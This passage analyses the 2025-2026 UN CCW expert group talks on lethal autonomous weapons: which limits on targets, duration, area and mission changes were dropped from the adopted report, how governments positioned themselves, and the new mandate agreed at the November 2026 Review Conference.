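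In its 2023 report, the group went further and advised states to limit, when necessary, the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Each state could decide for itself when a limit was necessary and how strict it should be, so the advice committed them to little. But Russia and the United States had accepted the list, and later drafts built on it.

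The parties then gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, so the result could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a rolling text and revised it as states commented. He put existing IHL in Box II of the text and obligations specific to autonomous weapons in Box III (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

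In the December version of the GGE on LAWS text, paragraph 7 of Box III listed measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. Four of them were limits:

- **Scale (7B).** States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. This is close to the ICRC's own reason for wanting limits.
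- **Changes to the mission (7C).** A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, for example by learning during use.
- **Stopping (7D).** People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it should have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody could recall would comply if its battery ran down.
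- **Place and objects (7E).** States should confine the weapon to a "defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects".

The law of war has no category of "military objects", only military objectives. The ICRC cites clause 7E as an earlier version of the restriction to objects that are military objectives by nature. A government could just as easily have read the clause as covering any object that is a lawful target, including a bus that an army has borrowed, and then it would only have repeated the duty of distinction. The perimeter was also a loose limit, because the clause did not require anyone to keep civilians out of it.

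Box III used stronger language elsewhere. It prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, and states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. All of this was provisional, because the group had agreed that no part of the text was settled until all of it was.

### What the group removed in 2026

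UNODA lists four later versions: a rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. The July draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects, but it required weapons to operate predictably, reliably, traceably and explainably, which the December text had not. Brazil later said that earlier versions had all mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but this is not true of the December text.

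In August the ICRC proposed restoring the restriction to objectives by nature and adding a ban on targeting people, so that the text would "not merely restate the provisions of IHL". But it made neither change a condition for going ahead, calling the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and urging states to preserve its existing provisions. Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly asked states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. This was probably realistic in a group that needed consensus, but it meant that supporters of strict limits went into the final session defending a text that already lacked two of the most important ones.

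On 3 September, In den Bosch explained why his revised draft omitted a paragraph from the earlier version, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria described the paragraph as dealing with manufacturing and related issues. Some delegations could not accept the word "shall" in it because it implied treaty language, but In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had. He therefore left the subject for possible future negotiations.

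He had kept the clause on predictability and reliability, with added explanation, although some delegations complained that its terms had no agreed meaning in IHL. Switzerland called the draft the minimum needed to move forward. Belgium also regretted the lost paragraph and warned against diluting the text further, saying that any changes should strengthen it.

The group nevertheless cut more from the text the next day. The text was still unfinished on the Friday afternoon, so in den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially ending late. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

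Negotiators dropped the clause on predictability, and they seem to have dropped the clause on changes to the mission in those last hours. A United Nations transcript shows that shortly before the break, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters. The following week, Norway and France both said the report contained no such limit.

### The adopted report beside the December text

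At a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference a week after the adoption, many delegations described what the report had kept and lost. The table compares the December text with their accounts in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and with Human Rights Watch's list of cuts. The UN's transcripts are machine-generated, and some record an interpreter's English, so individual words in the quotations may be wrong.

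| Subject | December 2025 text | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target types, duration, area, number of strikes | Limit them so that people can anticipate and control the effects | Probably survived in a general form |
| Military objects | Restrict use to them | Vanished by July, apparently not restored |
| Defined perimeter | Operate only inside one | No delegation reported its loss |
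| Changes to the mission | No significant change without a human | Vanished |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | One or both | No delegation reported its loss |
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Vanished |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed on 3 September |
| Legal review after modification | Required for significant changes | Vanished |
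| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Weakened to "control and human judgment" |

The evidence that the limits on scale survived is indirect. On 3 September, in den Bosch said that one of the measures for human control was "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", with some clarification added. That description fits the limits on targets, duration and area better than it fits any other measure in the list. Norway said the adopted report laid out some basic measures for keeping humans in control. The governments that listed the report's shortcomings did not mention these limits, though some went into detail.

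Any limits that remain in the report are unlikely to be specific. The ICRC complained that the report restates general principles and rules of IHL without turning them into operational guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons. Panama also regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group seems to have made little progress on limits since its 2023 report.

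The new phrase for the human role, "control and human judgment", is weaker in one respect because "human" describes only the judgement. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Italy added that people may exercise their judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control presumably includes boundaries that a person sets before launch, so limits could at least count as a form of human control under the report.

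Human Rights Watch also says that the text has lost ethical considerations and references to design and development, and that it now covers only IHL instead of all international law. In den Bosch described the human role as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly wider than IHL. On either account, the report contains little about police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime.

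In the report, every party accepted two points that the group had failed to agree on for a decade: using these weapons lawfully requires control and human judgement, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. France and Spain said the report also keeps the two-tier structure, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The governments that want a treaty could therefore be disappointed with the report and still call it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

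### Which weapons the limits would cover

The group also agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon, which could matter as much as the limits themselves. Before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the description applies to a system based on what it "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intentions or its primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not take a drone outside the rules by saying that it was mainly meant for a pilot to fly.

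The description also distinguishes a class of targets from a specific group. If a user sets a category, such as a type of vehicle, and the system selects which vehicles of that type to strike, the system is an autonomous weapon. If the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out a particular formation themselves, that formation counts as a "specific group of targets", and the system apparently falls outside the description. The American directive uses almost the same distinction to separate autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones.

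A sensor-fused shell fired at a tank formation that the crew had located might therefore fall outside any future limits. This seems reasonable when the formation is compact and the shell arrives quickly, but it is harder to justify when the formation has an hour to disperse among civilian traffic before the weapon arrives. A government that disliked limits on area and time could try to interpret the phrase "specific group" broadly, and the chair's statement would be useful evidence against that reading. Colombia and Ireland referred to the statement when they described the report as a basis for further work.

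### Restating the law, specifying it or adding to it

Some clauses in the drafts restated existing law. The December text prohibited directing attacks against civilians with an autonomous weapon, which is already illegal with any weapon. Others specified what an existing duty requires when using autonomous weapons. For instance, attackers must already take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and restricting how long a weapon searches is one way to do so. A few clauses would have added to the law. The restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature, for example, would have forbidden some attacks that are lawful today.

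Small changes of wording can move a clause from one group to another, and delegations' long arguments over a few words are often about this. "Limit the duration when the law requires it" restates the law. "Limit the duration so that the user can anticipate the effects" specifies it, at least on the ICRC's reading of the user's duties. "Limit the duration to one hour" adds to the law, because some longer attacks would be lawful.

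On 3 September, the United States asked that anything the text presented as a legal principle be "stated correctly and accurately", and that anything else be clearly presented as not being one. It called this a technical exercise and noted that the delegations belong to different treaties. The request is fair, because if a text mixes law with good practice, readers cannot tell whether a government that ignores a clause has broken the law or only declined advice.

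Türkiye raised the same problem over the word "must". In a statement for the record, it said that "must" in the report reflects existing obligations and binds each state only to the extent of its own obligations. Türkiye never joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons and much of the detailed law on attacks. It did not accept that these formulations reflect customary law binding on all states. It added that the references to human judgement and control create no new standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon.

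Türkiye had a practical reason to be careful. If a consensus report declares that all states "must" do something, lawyers may later cite it as evidence that the duty has become customary law, and governments that refused a treaty could be bound by its rules anyway. But Türkiye's reservation makes "must" much weaker, because what the word requires of Türkiye then depends on the treaties it has joined.

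This shows why restating the law can be harder than adding to it. States can restate a rule only if they agree on what the law already is, and after decades of joining different treaties they do not. A new treaty requires them to agree only on the new rule, which then binds those that join, whatever they thought of the old law. In the removed paragraph on manufacturing, for example, "shall" was a problem because the group was writing a report, but it would have been the normal verb in a treaty.

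The omission of the clause on unpredictable effects is more puzzling, because opponents of new law might have been expected to welcome a clause that restated existing law. Brazil regretted that the report did not recognise obligations derived from existing IHL, in particular the prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. A possible explanation is that Additional Protocol I covers effects that attackers cannot limit, and the draft added effects that they cannot anticipate. A government could regard the addition as new law, and a government that is not party to the Protocol might object to both parts. The ICRC described the ban on unpredictable weapons as an outstanding issue that had found broad support.

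Omitting a rule that earlier drafts contained may also lead someone to argue that states considered and rejected it. Panama tried to prevent that argument by saying that nobody could interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Its statement helps, but a sentence in the report would have been better.

### What the governments want

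Russia wants little more than a restatement of existing law. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for "any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepts that humans must control these weapons, but says the form of control "should be left up to states to decide". On that view, even a clause that only specifies existing duties goes too far if it prescribes how armies carry them out.

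The American position leaves more room for limits on area or duration. The United States said that the group should keep clarifying how IHL applies and "what specific measures states should implement" to comply with it. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. Such a text could include the limits as recommended measures. But in March Reuters reported (via ThePrint) that the United States and Russia, among others, opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient.

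The United States and its critics also disagree about why the report contains so little. The United States said that the group lacked the time to reach consensus on some topics, such as when to review modified weapons. Human Rights Watch blames several governments, including the United States and Russia, for demanding changes to clauses that had broad support. Austria, without naming any country, complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations introduced at the last minute. Both accounts may be accurate, because governments that reopen paragraphs in the final week leave less time to agree on them.

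Türkiye said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. India viewed the elements more favourably, saying they "build upon and concretize" the guiding principles, but it asked for further deliberation instead of negotiations. It also said that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided" and that states face different security realities. China, which spoke only briefly, supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and a mandate acceptable to all. This position neither commits China to binding limits nor rules them out.

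The United Kingdom welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus, with discussions grounded in IHL. It did not say whether the result should be binding. France listed missing elements that experts should return to, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission, reviews of modified weapons and the details of testing. It said it could support a mandate to negotiate, but recognised that others disagreed and was ready to accept a less ambitious one.

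Austria told the meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". It wanted a protocol to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, and feared that many national interpretations would undermine the law. Ireland said that simply renewing the old mandate was no longer appropriate. Ireland and Norway had worked with Brazil on a joint statement in which 47 states called for negotiations, and Algeria had delivered a similar statement for the African parties. Norway said that states still had to decide "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie".

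Singapore gave the most thoughtful argument for waiting. It accepted that many people would see a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but said a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside. This is a serious objection to a treaty that only willing states join, but a less convincing reason for endless discussion, because states with these weapons have a growing stake in them and may be no readier to accept limits in five years. To get round part of the problem, Switzerland and Norway suggested combining binding rules with politically binding commitments or practical guidelines. The strictest limits could then go into whichever part would attract enough support.

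The ICRC called the report "a missed opportunity, but it is far from a dead end". To discourage anyone from renewing the group's old mandate, the ICRC's representative listed a dozen ways to say it was complete, from "finished" to "discharged", and concluded that only a treaty negotiation made sense as the next step. A post from the Lieber Institute at West Point likewise describes the report as doing little more than restating existing IHL, but its title credits the UN with having given the world time to understand the weapons.

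Campaigners tracked both the wording of the rolling text and the number of governments willing to negotiate on the basis of it. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to do so, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW. After that year's September session, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. This majority is politically useful, but because the CCW decides by consensus, it cannot restore any of the limits removed from the text.

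The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

### The Review Conference and the new mandate

The parties met in Geneva from Monday 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. On the last night, diplomats spent hours on a few words, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

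They agreed that the expert group would work by consensus for two years from 2027 on an instrument whose legal form they left open. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the decision as opening a path towards an international agreement, and noted that countries with the technology were reluctant. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the decision a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Van Rooijen said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

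The new mandate is more than the renewal that Austria and Ireland feared. The group now has to write an instrument, rather than collect elements that one might contain. That should make it harder to put off questions such as whether a weapon may change its own mission. But the decision does not oblige any government to accept a treaty, and a government that would tolerate a limit as guidance may oppose the same wording if it might become binding. Leaving the legal form open until late could therefore make every clause harder to agree on, because governments do not know how much they are conceding.

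The group may also run short of time. If it keeps meeting for ten days a year, as it did under its old mandate, it will have twenty days to write the instrument, though it needed thirty for the elements. In September the United States had said that an instrument would require more sessions each year and smaller groups to work on particular legal or technical issues. Such groups could be a good place to work out limits on area and duration, since these depend on sensors, speeds and the age of information as much as on law. They could also give a reluctant government more opportunities to delay.

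The states that want stricter limits have more influence in the UN General Assembly, which can pass a resolution by majority vote. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution that called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The resolution was easier to support because it did not settle what the negotiations should produce, so the vote does not show that 156 governments support a ban on targeting people or a restriction to objectives by nature. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the vote added pressure on the Geneva talks without changing their rules.

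Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials think states should be prepared to consider a new process outside the CCW. Campaigners can cite the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated elsewhere. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because using different forums could deepen divisions. South Korea is also concerned about fragmentation. A separate treaty could restore the limits dropped from the September report, including those that add to existing law. However, the United States and Russia would probably not join, and their agreement was the main reason for keeping the talks in Geneva.
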